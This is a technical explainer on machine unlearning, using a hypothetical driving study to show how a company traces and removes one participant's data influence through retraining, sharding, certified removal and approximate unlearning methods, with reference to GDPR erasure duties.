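To remove P's influence, the company has to find everything it made from P's choices, then retrain without those choices. How hard the search is depends on lineage, the record of which data went into which model. If the company kept no such record, it has to piece one together from file dates, old scripts and its engineers' memories.

### What the company has to find

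P's 100 log entries are the easiest to find because they carry P's name or code. Much of the rest doesn't.

| Item | How P's choices got into it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The 100 entries, with backups and engineers' own copies | Deletes P's entries |
| Derived features | Figures calculated from the log, such as P's usual braking distance or the average speed of all drivers | Deletes P's figures and recalculates the shared ones |
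| Inferred preferences | 100 records that P ranked one option above the other | Deletes them |
| Synthetic data | Simulated crossings from a model fitted to the log | Generates them again without P |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Deletes those that postdate P's data |
| Value model | Both learned rates | Retrains it |
| Policy | Brakes trained to score well on those rates | Retrains it on the new value model |
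| Distilled and fine-tuned models | Software for the cheaper car and for another country | Rebuilds them from the new policy |

Shared averages are easy to miss. If the company rescales every recorded speed by the average for all 1,000 drivers, P's speeds contribute to that average and so affect everyone's data, but a search for P's code won't find it. Engineers can also overlook synthetic data because none of the simulated drivers is a real person.

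Checkpoints need sorting before anyone deletes them. One saved before the model trained on P's data is worth keeping because training can restart from it. Resuming training from a later one would bring back P's influence.

The lineage record can itself identify P. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that repeats a training run without the removed records. The system deletes the records' content but keeps their identifiers to mark which places in the run to leave empty. Abdullah X warns that this may conflict with a deletion policy if an identifier reveals who someone is, and suggests replacing identifiers with coded markers.

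### Why the policy needs retraining too

If the company refits only the value model, the hand-control value changes but the cars brake exactly as before, because the braking software used the value model only during training. The software's weights will reflect the old value until the company retrains the software.

The company also has to choose where that training starts. After altering the reward model, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their existing chatbot on the prompts it had handled badly and kept it close to its old behaviour on all others. They preferred this to retraining partly because retraining would remove the misleading comparisons' influence from the whole chatbot, which could make its other answers worse. A person requesting erasure, however, wants their data's influence removed from the whole chatbot. The company should therefore change the value model first, as they did,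 but start from a policy that has never trained on a value model containing P's choices.

The same problem extends to the software for the cheaper car. Companies often make such models by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". Quan, Li and Montana (2025) explain in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* that removing data from the teacher normally means retraining the entire student, even if the student never saw that data.

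The company can stop early if removing P leaves the value model unchanged, as it does for the rounded overall value. This is unlikely with a large network, because retraining would change almost all its weights.

### Models that nobody can trace

Some derived models are outside the company's control. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Karlstad University in Sweden, uses its title phrase for models that others have built from an earlier one without enough transparency to trace them. Companies in a supply chain typically know only their direct suppliers and customers. If the driving company licenses its policy to a carmaker, which adapts it and sells it to a taxi firm, the driving company may never hear of the taxi firm, and the taxi firm may not know that P's study took place.

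If the model contains P's personal data, the controller's duties depend on how it shared the model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The company keeps the model and lets customers use it as an online service. It then has only its own copy to update.
- It gives the model to particular customers. Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to notify each of them of the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. P can ask who they are. In CNIL's view, as the survey reports it, the company would also have to send them an updated model and, if necessary, bind them by contract to use only that version.
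- It publishes the model for anyone to download. Under Article 17(2), it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, taking account of the available technology and the cost.

Once a model is published, it is nearly impossible to reach everyone who has downloaded it. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that people have downloaded Llama, Meta's family of models, more than a billion times. They suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as other software does, but they expect limited bandwidth and weak enforcement to hinder it.

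They conclude that companies can't yet enforce erasure effectively across these supply chains. They reviewed the literature, so their evidence doesn't show how often companies lose track of a model. Companies that know only their direct customers could still pass a notice along, with the driving company telling the carmaker and the carmaker telling the taxi firm. But a single company without records would stop the notice from going further, and a notice alone doesn't remove anything from a model. The carmaker would still have to repeat its own adaptation on the updated policy.

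Retraining without a participant's data is harder still when a model learns continually, because each version starts from the one before and so depends on all the earlier data. If P's choices entered the third version of the braking software, the company has to deal with every version from the third onward that is still in use.

### Retraining from scratch

Full retraining is the simplest form of exact unlearning, meaning any procedure whose result has the same distribution as training without the removed data. In the driving study, it would go like this:

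1. List P's records and everything the company derived from them.
2. Rebuild the training data from the other 999 drivers, including the shared averages and the synthetic crossings.
3. Load starting weights that predate P's data, or start from random ones.
4. Choose the training settings again without P's data.
5. Train the value model.
6. Train the policy on the new value model, then rebuild the models derived from it.
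7. Test the new models, put them into service, and delete the old weights.

Step 5 has only one correct result for the two learned rates, but it can have many for a neural network, because training one involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two engineers who use different seeds will get different weights from the same 999 drivers' data.

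Reusing the same seed doesn't guarantee the same weights. Training processes records in small batches, so removing P's records can move later ones into different batches. Computers also round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference. Abdullah X tested this on a language model with 160 million parameters. He removed the same records in three ways: leaving their places empty, shrinking the batches, and repacking the remaining records into full batches. The three methods produced different weights, even though the retained data was identical.

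"The model trained without P" can therefore refer to more than one set of weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines successful removal as producing each possible model with the same probability as training without the data would. Two retrainings can meet this definition and still have different weights, so the difference doesn't show that either used P's data.

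This gives the company some freedom it could misuse. If it retrained with 20 different seeds and kept the model that behaved most like the old one, that choice would restore some of P's influence. The company should fix the seed beforehand, or choose among the retrained models using a test that involves neither P's data nor the old model.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step changes the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues keep them the same when they retrain, which is fine if the removed data did not influence them. But developers often try several settings and keep the one that best predicts people's choices, so the removed data may have affected which one they kept.

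Suppose the company has a setting that pulls the rates of small groups towards the overall rate. P's unusual choices made the hand-control rate look unreliable, so the company chose to pull it halfway. If it retrains without P but keeps this setting, the new hand-control rate is about 72.8% instead of 75.6%. P's records are gone but still affect the result through the setting. To remove this effect, the company has to repeat the search for settings using only the other 999 drivers, which takes several training runs instead of one.

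### What retraining costs

#### Small value models

The company can refit its two rates in seconds. Retraining a chatbot's reward model takes longer. A reward model is usually a language model with an added layer, so small language models give a rough idea of how long retraining might take. In Abdullah X's experiments, further training took about 6 minutes for the 160-million-parameter model, 29 minutes for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and 53 minutes for one with 2.8 billion. Each run processed about 20,000 examples on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training.

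Bourtoule and colleagues found that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data. On that basis, training the largest of these models on the remaining 99,900 choices would take four to five hours, if each choice were about as long as one of the examples. These times exclude the original training of the language model, which the company needn't repeat because it didn't use P's data.

#### Large policies

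Training a policy on a value model can take far more computing. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports using 32 data-centre GPUs for about 48 hours per run, or 1,536 GPU-hours, for every policy except one with 32 billion parameters. Each run trained one policy, so searching for settings or training a set of derived models would take more GPU-hours. Developers of the largest commercial chatbots rarely publish comparable figures, but their training runs probably use much more computing.

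A company that objects to retraining because of the cost should therefore give separate figures for the value model and the policy. Whether a high cost justifies refusing P's request is a further legal question.

#### Restarting partway through

Starting from a checkpoint can save part of the cost, depending on where P's records fell in the training order. If a run uses each record once, and P's m records are scattered at random, the company can expect to repeat a share of about

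m / (m + 1)

If P had contributed only one record, the company would have to repeat half the run on average. With P's 100 records, it would have to repeat about 99%, because at least one of them probably came very early. If the company had used P's records last, it would have to repeat only the final 0.1%.

Abdullah X's results fit this pattern. When he removed a random 5% of the records from the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training data, the repeat run took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original, so the method saved almost no time. It was exact, reproducing every weight of a separate run made by the same rules. The method works only if the company recorded the original run in detail and kept a suitable checkpoint.

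### Training in separate parts

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The company divides its data into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between them. It combines the models' outputs to score an action. When P withdraws, the company retrains only the models whose shards contained P's data.

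The original method combines answers by majority vote, which suits a model that picks a category. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), an experimental comparison, needed other ways to combine results for tasks such as estimating totals. A value model outputs a score, so the company could average the scores.

Suppose the company had divided its 1,000 drivers into 20 shards of 50, keeping each driver's choices together. P's withdrawal would then affect one shard, and the company would retrain one model on the other 49 drivers' 4,900 choices. If K participants withdraw and their shards are random, the expected share of shards affected is

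1 − (1 − 1/20)^K

The same formula applies if the company scatters individual records across the shards, except that K then counts records.

| Who withdraws | How the company stored their records | Expected share of shards affected |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | All in one shard | 5% |
| Ten participants | Each participant in one shard | 40% |
| Fifty participants | Each participant in one shard | 92% |
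| P alone | 100 records scattered | 99% |

If each participant's records are scattered across the shards, P's withdrawal alone would probably affect all 20, and SISA would save nothing. To avoid this, the company has to put all of a participant's records in the same shard before it trains.

Handling withdrawals together also saves computation. If the company dealt with fifty letters one at a time, it would retrain a shard fifty times, which takes as much computation as two and a half full retrainings. Handling all fifty in one batch would take at most 92% of the computation of a single full retraining, though the company can wait to collect a batch only until the deadline for replying. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards, or 60 requests in this case.

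SISA can save more time within each shard by adding the data in stages, called slices, and saving a checkpoint before each one. If P's data is in the last slice, the company repeats only that stage. On average, though, slicing reduces the retraining of a shard by at most a third, because withdrawn data is as likely to be in an early slice as in a late one.

#### The cost in accuracy

Each model in SISA learns from less data, so the combined model can be less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into 20 shards of 50 slices each and measured an accuracy loss of less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, one using shopping records and the other images of house numbers. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast for 8 requests on the shopping data, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on the house numbers.

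The results were much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast, and the model's five best guesses included the right category 19.45 percentage points less often. Starting from a model already trained on other images helped. In one such test, with ten shards and 100 categories, the drop was less than one percentage point.

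Small groups are likely to lose the most. If the company spreads its ten hand-control drivers at random over 20 shards, about 12 of the models will be trained without data from any of them. The company could put all ten in the same shard and use only the model trained on that shard for hand-control drivers, but P's withdrawal would then change that model as much as it changes the hand-control rate now.

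Adding shards reduces the retraining needed for each withdrawal, but gives the company more models to train and maintain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, describes this trade-off as unresolved and gives it as a reason for the interest in approximate methods.

SISA's guarantee also depends on why people withdraw. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), it holds when requests don't depend on the models the company has released. If drivers leave because they dislike how the cars behave, the old model has influenced which data remains. The paper shows how to restore a guarantee by choosing each shard's records independently, so a record can fall into several shards or none.

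#### Extending the separation to the policy

Splitting up the value model doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed to retrain the policy. If the policy learns from the average of 20 value models, it depends on all of them, so replacing one means retraining the whole policy. SISA would then save hours on the value model but nothing on the policy, which takes more compute to retrain.

Quan and colleagues solve the equivalent problem in distillation by splitting the student as well. Each part of the student learns only from its own group of teacher models, so a change to one teacher affects only one part. With 32 teachers and 32 student parts, retraining the student was about 32 times as fast. The student classified 97.16% of handwritten digits correctly, and a student made with ordinary SISA classified 97.08% correctly. On a harder task with 100 categories, both students were right only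 26–27% of the time, and the teacher was right 30.5% of the time.

The driving company could likewise train 20 policies, each on its own value model, and combine their decisions. Every car would then have to run 20 policies at once. Quan and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well this would work for braking.

### Newer exact methods

SISA takes a model out of service while it retrains. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this by keeping the main model's weights fixed and training small add-ons to its layers. The first add-on learns from the first slice of data, the second from the first two slices, and so on. If P's data is in the third of five slices, the company can immediately switch off the last three add-ons and keep using the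 first two.

This also discards what the last three add-ons learned from other drivers. If P's data is in the first slice, the company has to discard all five add-ons. The method therefore trains several copies of the model with the slices in different orders, so that after a withdrawal the company can use the copy that loses least. This requires more training at the start but reduces retraining later.

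Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, go further and fine-tune a separate model for each person. They add up the weight changes from each model and store only the total. When P withdraws, the company retrains P's model and subtracts its weight changes from the total. In a test with 500 Twitter users, removing one user required retraining only on that user's data, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have required retraining on data from the other 499.

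Merging so many models can badly reduce accuracy. In one test, a merger of 200 models was no better than the model before fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues largely fix this by storing a "mask" for each person, which selects the parts of the merged model that suit that person. On a set of 100 medical papers, with each paper treated as a person, masks raised the score from 37.4 to 80.7.

The masks help less when values are shared. They improve the model's answers for the people whose data trained it, but the driving company wants one braking policy that works for everyone. Without masks, it would have to use the merged model, which is weaker. A mask is also a set of per-user parameters, so storing one for each driver would make it harder to argue that the model contains no personal data.

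The subtraction is exact only if the company can reproduce P's model perfectly, with the same software, hardware and random seed. The company also needs P's 100 choices, so it must finish the subtraction before it erases the log. It can subtract P's contribution only from a model it built this way. If it trained its value model on all 1,000 drivers together, it must retrain on the other 999 to remove P's contribution exactly.

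## Removing the participant's influence by machine unlearning

Retraining removes P's influence exactly but can be expensive, and sharding helps only if the company planned for it. Approximate unlearning adjusts the company's existing weights to resemble weights trained without P. This is usually much cheaper, but the company has to show that they are similar enough.

### How close the model has to be

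Making a model's weights similar to those of a model trained without a record isn't enough to hide that the record was used. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, show this with a model that has a separate weight for each training record, which is exactly zero only if the record wasn't in the training data. If a removal method shrinks that weight to almost zero, the model is very close to one trained without the record, but anyone who sees the weight can still tell the record was there. If the company's value model had a personal number for P, changing it from −1.39 to −0.01 would likewise leave evidence that P's data had been used.

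Guo and colleagues therefore compare how likely each possible model is. Let A be a training procedure that includes some randomness, D the dataset, x the record to remove, and M the removal method. M provides (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(A(D), D, x) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D without x) is in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no model is more than about 10.5% likelier to come from removal than from retraining, or the other way round. A δ above 0 allows this limit to fail with a small probability. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition with both numbers at 0.

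The formula resembles the one for differential privacy but is less demanding. Differential privacy limits P's effect on the model from the start, whereas certified removal lets P's data change the model freely until P withdraws. A differentially private model therefore already satisfies certified removal, even if the company does nothing when P leaves. Some models allow certified removal without being differentially private. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and copies the label of the most similar one, so deleting a record removes its influence completely.

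Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) argue in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* that even this standard is too strict, because it protects against an attacker who might hold all the remaining training data. They would protect only against someone who obtains what the system has stored, so a company that stores less has less to hide. That would be enough if erasure is meant only to keep participants' data secret, but not if it is also meant to give them control over how the data is used.

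### The Newton step

For simple models, a short calculation can replace retraining. Suppose the loss for each driver is ½(w − that driver's own rate)², which measures how badly a learned rate w fits that driver. The company chooses the w that minimises the sum of these losses over all 1,000 drivers, which is the drivers' average rate, 0.70.

1. At the lowest point, the slope of the total loss is zero, so the drivers' individual slopes cancel out.
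2. P's slope is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the other 999 slopes must add up to −0.50.
3. Without P, the total slope at 0.70 is therefore −0.50, and the lowest point has moved to a higher rate.
4. The slope changes as w changes, by 1 for each driver. This rate of change is the curvature, and for 999 drivers it is 999.
5. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the distance to the new lowest point, 0.50/999.

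The new rate is 0.70 + 0.50/999 = 0.7005, exactly the figure from the leave-one-out comparison. The same step gives the right rate for hand-control drivers.

Isaac Newton's method for finding a minimum repeats this kind of step until it arrives. One step is enough here because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. For a model with many weights, Guo and colleagues write the update as

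new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ · Δ

Δ is the gradient of P's loss, meaning its slope in every direction. H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvatures of everyone else's loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ serves the same purpose as dividing by 999. According to *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), statisticians first used this update to measure how anomalous a data point was by calculating how far the parameters would move without it.

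The company's value model stores a gap in value instead of a rate and fits it by maximum likelihood, so the loss is no longer quadratic. At the old hand-control gap of 0.847, the loss without P's data has a slope of 900 × 0.70 − 680 = −50 and a curvature of 900 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 189. One Newton step adds 50/189, or 0.265, which brings the gap to 1.112, close to the correct value of 1.128.

| Calculation for the hand-control drivers | Gap in value | As a rate |
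|---|---|---|
| Original model, with P | 0.847 | 70.0% |
| Influence function | 1.085 | 74.8% |
| One Newton step | 1.112 | 75.2% |
| Two Newton steps | 1.128 | 75.6% |
| Refitting without P | 1.128 | 75.6% |

An influence function measures how fast the weights would change if a record counted slightly more or less in training. To estimate the effect of removing P, the company extrapolates at that rate to the point where P's records count for nothing. Guo and colleagues also call their own update an influence function, but the standard formula, unlike theirs, keeps P's records in the curvature, so the company divides by 210 instead of 189 and the estimate falls further short.

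For drivers in general, the gap after one Newton step differs from the gap after refitting by only about a millionth. Guo and colleagues show that this error shrinks with the square of the size of the training set, so the Newton step is least accurate in small groups, where P's influence is greatest.

### Hiding the remaining error

After one Newton step, the hand-control gap is 1.112, but it should be 1.128. The slope of the loss at 1.112 isn't quite zero, and in a larger model the direction of the remaining slope could reveal something about the removed record. Guo and colleagues hide that direction by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The term shifts the lowest point of the loss by a random amount, so an observer can't tell the leftover error from the random shift.

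The noise has to be large enough to cover the largest gradient that removal could leave, divided by ε. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation c times that value, δ is at most 1.5 · exp(−c²/2), so a c of about 4.9 gives a δ of about 0.00001.

This needs much less noise than differential privacy because it hides only the error, not P's whole contribution. For the ten hand-control drivers, with ε at 1, one Newton step would leave a slope of about 5.5 if the departing driver had never given way. This calculation leaves out a small penalty on large weights that the method also requires. Noise sized to cover that slope would typically move the learned rate by about half a percentage point, compared with about ten points for differential privacy at the same ε.

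The company has to add the noise before anyone withdraws. If it trained the value model without noise, it can still take the Newton step, but it can't claim this certificate for the result. In models with very many parameters, a single Newton step may also require too much noise. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that the noise can damage parts of the model that should stay intact, and that much less noise is enough with a second step.

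### How many people can leave

The leftover errors add up, and in the worst case, according to Guo and colleagues, the remaining slope grows in proportion to the number of removals. If the company chose its noise to give an ε of 0.1 for one removal, ten removals could raise ε to 1, and some models could then be about 2.7 times as likely after removal as after retraining. The company has to set a limit in advance and retrain when it reaches it. It can also remove several records in a single step, which suits P, whose 100 choices should be removed together.

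The need to keep a model accurate also limits how many records it can forget. Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh defined deletion capacity in 2021. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates it as the largest number of records a method can forget while the model's extra error on new data stays within a set bound. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) reports a proof by Sekhari and colleagues that for some problems deletion capacity has a ceiling, even if the removal method can use all the remaining data. Sekhari and colleagues also showed that differentially private training can achieve unlearning. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), Huang and Canonne worked out exactly how much deletion capacity this training can provide.

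Deletion capacity is measured in records, so a capacity of 1,000 would cover only ten drivers who each contributed 100 choices. A company that quotes a capacity to participants should first convert it to a number of people.

### Whether P's records are enough

If the company keeps only the trained model and P's records, it can't in general unlearn P's data, as Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. For an average, it nearly can, because calculating 0.70 + 0.50/999 requires only the old rate, P's rate and the number of drivers.

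The median is one of their examples. Suppose a study has three drivers, the model stores their median rate, and P's rate is 20%. If the others' rates are 70% and 72%, the median is 70%, and removing P changes it to 71%. If the others' rates are 70% and 98%, the median is still 70%, but removing P changes it to 84%. A method that receives only the stored 70% and P's 20% can't determine which new median is correct.

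Radić and colleagues prove similar results for other common learning methods, including a standard linear classifier. A model can avoid the problem by storing more about its training data. A simple model that normally stores one boundary point must store at least roughly m times as much information to support the deletion of up to m records. This could undermine the protection of participants, because a model that stores more about its training data is more likely to contain personal data. The alternative is to keep the remaining data, or a suitable summary of it, outside the model.

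Their result also matters for large language models, because several popular unlearning methods take as input little more than the model and the data to forget. Radić and colleagues note that these methods work well in some settings and fail in others.

### What fails in deep networks

The guarantee Guo and colleagues prove for the Newton step covers only linear models whose loss has exactly one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and engineers often stop training before reaching one. A Newton step then moves the weights towards a nearby low point. But P's data helped bring the weights to that area, and a model trained without P might have ended up somewhere else.

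The Hessian is also too big to invert exactly, so engineers have to approximate it. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion billion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Even with a perfect Hessian, the Newton step would be unreliable. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, cite studies showing that the curvature of neural networks is close to zero in most directions. If the slope is 0.5 and the curvature is 0.001, the Newton step is 500 units long, far beyond the region where the calculation is valid. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the curvature, which keeps the step short but makes the result depend on the constant chosen.

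Researchers are trying to extend certificates to losses with many low points, for example in *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024). Developers may be able to get a certificate for a chatbot-sized value model more simply, by freezing the underlying language model and training only the added linear layer on people's choices. They would then be fitting a logistic regression, one of the models for which Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee. The company could certify that it had removed P's choices from that layer, provided it had added noise and the frozen part had never learned from P. A value model trained this way might be less accurate, and the certificate wouldn't cover the policy.

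### Methods for large models

Most unlearning methods for large models provide no certificate and fine-tune the existing weights towards a new objective. Feng and colleagues describe a common objective with two parts: one worsens the model's fit to the records it should forget, and the other penalises moving far from the original weights, with the penalty multiplied by a number λ.

#### Gradient ascent

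Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model fits its records better. Gradient ascent adjusts them so that the model fits the records to be forgotten less well. In the driving example, this would push the learned rate away from P's 20%.

Suppose each step increases the distance between the overall rate and P's rate by 1%. The first step raises the overall rate from 70% to 70.5%, ten times the correct change, and after 48 steps it exceeds 100%. The method provides no way to identify the correct stopping point, 70.05%.

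The penalty can hold the rate in place, but the rate will be correct only if λ is suitable. With a penalty of λ times the squared distance from 0.70, gradient ascent settles at the correct overall rate if λ is 500 and at the correct hand-control rate if λ is 5. A company that uses one λ for both rates will get at least one of them wrong. Each of these λ values is half the size of its group, so the penalty is standing in for the curvature that the Newton step uses, and in a neural network a single λ has to stand in for an entire Hessian.

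#### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the records to forget as examples of answers the model should not prefer. *CALIBURN* (2026) uses a closely related objective based on r, an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under a reference model. In the simplest version, training tries to reduce r / (1 + r). This is 0.5 when the two models agree, about 0.09 when the new model gives the answer a tenth as often, and about 0.01 when it gives it a hundredth as often. Further reductions gain very little, so training lowers the answer's probability less strongly as r falls, and the model is less likely to be ruined than under plain gradient ascent.

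The objective is still lowest when the unwanted answer never appears. A driving model trained without P would still predict "drive on" about 30% of the time, because the other drivers did that too. Reducing that share towards zero would remove far more than P contributed.

#### Fine-tuning on the remaining data

The company could also continue training on the other 999 drivers and hope that P's influence fades. This works for a single rate, because the loss without P has only one lowest point and training eventually finds it. But a large network may already fit the other drivers so well that further training barely changes it. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) warn in *SIMU* that this method can cause too little forgetting, while gradient ascent can cause too much.

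Many developers therefore combine gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on two language models using TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The plain version severely damaged the smaller model, which has about a billion parameters. Its rate of exact answers about the real world fell from 48.71% to 0.85%. A version that also used approximate curvature kept the rate at 38.46%.

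The paper's own method, SIMU, finds the neurons that contribute most to the answers the model should forget, then restricts most of the changes to those neurons and to the parts of the network that relate words to one another. After this, the smaller model answered 42.74% of the real-world questions exactly. The share of questions it answered about the authors to be forgotten fell from 77.5% to 10.25%.

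The overall score in these tests is higher the closer a model gets to zero on the forgotten authors. This is reasonable for facts about invented people, which the model could have learned only from the records in question. It would be the wrong target for P, because the other drivers' records also support most of what P's records taught the model.

### Suppressing an answer or removing a contribution

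*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deals only with a model's output. The developers choose a subject to forget, such as the novelist Stephen King, and collect terms associated with him from the model's own answers. They then train the model with rewards for avoiding those terms. The method does not use the original training data.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested several versions of the reward on 20 subjects, using a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Training with a reward that falls as forbidden terms become more frequent lowered the model's score on fill-in-the-blank questions about the subjects from 0.657 to 0.379, where 1 would mean recovering the full answer. On adversarial prompts designed to extract the same information, the score fell from 0.629 to 0.417. The model also became worse at questions about related subjects, dropping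 from 0.604 to 0.474 on fill-in-the-blank questions. The new rewards reached a similar level of forgetting up to three times as fast as the older reward, which checked only whether any forbidden term appeared.

The driving company has no equivalent list of forbidden terms. P contributed to a number that the model uses at every crossing, and neither "give way" nor "drive on" is P's answer. If the company stopped the software from driving on wherever P had done so, the cars would behave differently at those crossings, but the model's hand-control value would still be 0.85.

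A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing the effect of data from a model and preventing the model from producing certain outputs are different goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A chatbot may reproduce the contents of a document it was never trained on because other documents in its training data contain the same information, and it may still have a person's details in its weights even if it refuses to discuss that person.

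Later work has only partly taken up this distinction. In 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues drew a roughly corresponding one between untraining and unlearning. But that same year, Zaradoukas and colleagues still presented the GDPR as a reason for their work, although their method never identifies anyone's training records. Controlling outputs has some merit, since a person whose address a chatbot reveals mainly wants it to stop. P has no such complaint about a braking system, so only removing the data would meet P's request.

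### Unlearning in the reward model first

Liu and colleagues' two-stage chatbot method comes closest to what the driving company needs. But its purpose is to improve poor answers, and this affects what it removes.

For each poor answer, the method searches the reward model's training data for human comparisons that could explain why the answer scored well. It represents the answer and the comparisons as points in the reward model's internal space, then selects nearby comparisons until a weighted average of them matches the answer as closely as the data allows. In one example, a chatbot suggested leggings for a job interview, and the method traced this partly to a comparison in which an annotator preferred advice on casual trousers.

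The developers then update the reward model by gradient ascent on the selected comparisons, and fine-tune the policy as described earlier, with a penalty for changing its good answers. In one test, the first stage removed the influence of 1,073 comparisons, or 2.4% of the reward model's training data.

Liu and colleagues tested language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on dialogue and summarising. Their baselines were chatbots trained with PPO and ReMax, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. For the smallest model, the PPO chatbot's answers were judged better than those of the chatbot before reinforcement learning 68.3% of the time. After unlearning, this rose to 76.4%. A separate reward model judged the answers, and evaluation with GPT-4 also showed an improvement.

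The company can't use these win rates to check whether it has removed somebody's influence. The paper never tests the unlearned chatbot against one retrained without the selected comparisons. If those comparisons had been useful, faithful removal should have made the answers slightly worse, so a higher win rate could be a sign of removing too much. The method also selects comparisons by their similarity to a bad answer, regardless of who made them.

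The company could replace the selection step with a list of P's 100 choices. It would still have to decide how many steps of gradient ascent to take, and the paper offers no rule based on retraining. The second stage is also a problem, because its penalty for changing other answers prevents damage by keeping the policy close to its old behaviour, which P's data helped shape. When Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty, the smallest model's win rate over PPO rose from 76.5% to 88.2% on the problem prompts but fell from 73.4% to 43.7% on all validation prompts.

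Even if the company starts the new policy from weights that predate P's data, any error in the value model carries over. With one Newton step, the brakes would learn from a hand-control gap of 1.112 instead of the correct 1.128.

Feng and colleagues also use unlearning to improve a chatbot. They measured how unlearning each of 150 groups of 32 bad examples changed a LLaMA2 language model. The model's alignment with human preferences improved after unlearning some groups and worsened after others, so their method, U2A, chooses which examples to unlearn and how strongly. That suits the goal of improving a model, but when P withdraws, the company can't keep the influence of some of P's choices because they make its software perform better.

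### Measuring one person's feedback

Before removing P's influence from a large value model, the company may want to know how big that influence is. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how individual human comparisons affect a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. They calculated whether each comparison raised or lowered the model's error on a chosen set of test examples.

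To test whether the estimates were useful, the researchers reversed some labels in 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. They reversed 6.56% to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17% to favour flattering ones in another, then used the influence scores to look for the reversed labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Other methods that rank examples by a score reached about 0.6.

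The method also found problems in the original data. When people checked the 100 comparisons with the most harmful estimated influence, they judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. In another experiment, a simulated expert labelled a small test set and a simulated novice labelled the training data. Using influence scores to adjust the novice's priorities raised the novice's agreement with the expert by 15.8%.

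The driving company could estimate P's effect with the method of Min and colleagues, who did not themselves remove anyone's data. It would add up the influence of P's 100 choices on the model's score at a particular crossing. The computing time looks manageable. For 100,000 comparisons, the size of the driving log, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and the rest of the calculation took about 92 seconds.

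The compressed gradients come from individual records, so the company would have to delete P's gradients along with the log. It should also treat the estimate with caution, because the error could grow with the size of the network, and Min and colleagues explain that measuring it directly is infeasible for large language models. They tested whether the scores could find bad labels, which requires only that the worst examples rank near the top, but subtracting P's contribution requires the size and direction of the change to be right for every weight.

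### Deleting a person's trajectories from a policy

A company may also train a policy directly on recorded behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed log of trajectories, each a series of situations, actions and rewards. If the driving company gave every recorded action a reward and trained its braking policy this way, P's choices would affect the policy without a separate value model.

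*TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to remove the influence of chosen trajectories on such a policy. The method first changes the policy's estimate of how much reward it can expect after taking an action in a given situation, lowering it for the trajectories to forget and raising it for the rest. A second phase keeps training stable by bringing the policy's expected rewards in the remaining situations back towards those of the original policy.

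They tested six learning algorithms on three simulated movement tasks. According to their own auditing tool, the method removed 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5% of the targeted trajectories. It took about 1.5% as long as retraining would. The altered policies' rewards differed from those of retrained policies by an average of 2.2%, 0.9% and 1.6% in the three tasks.

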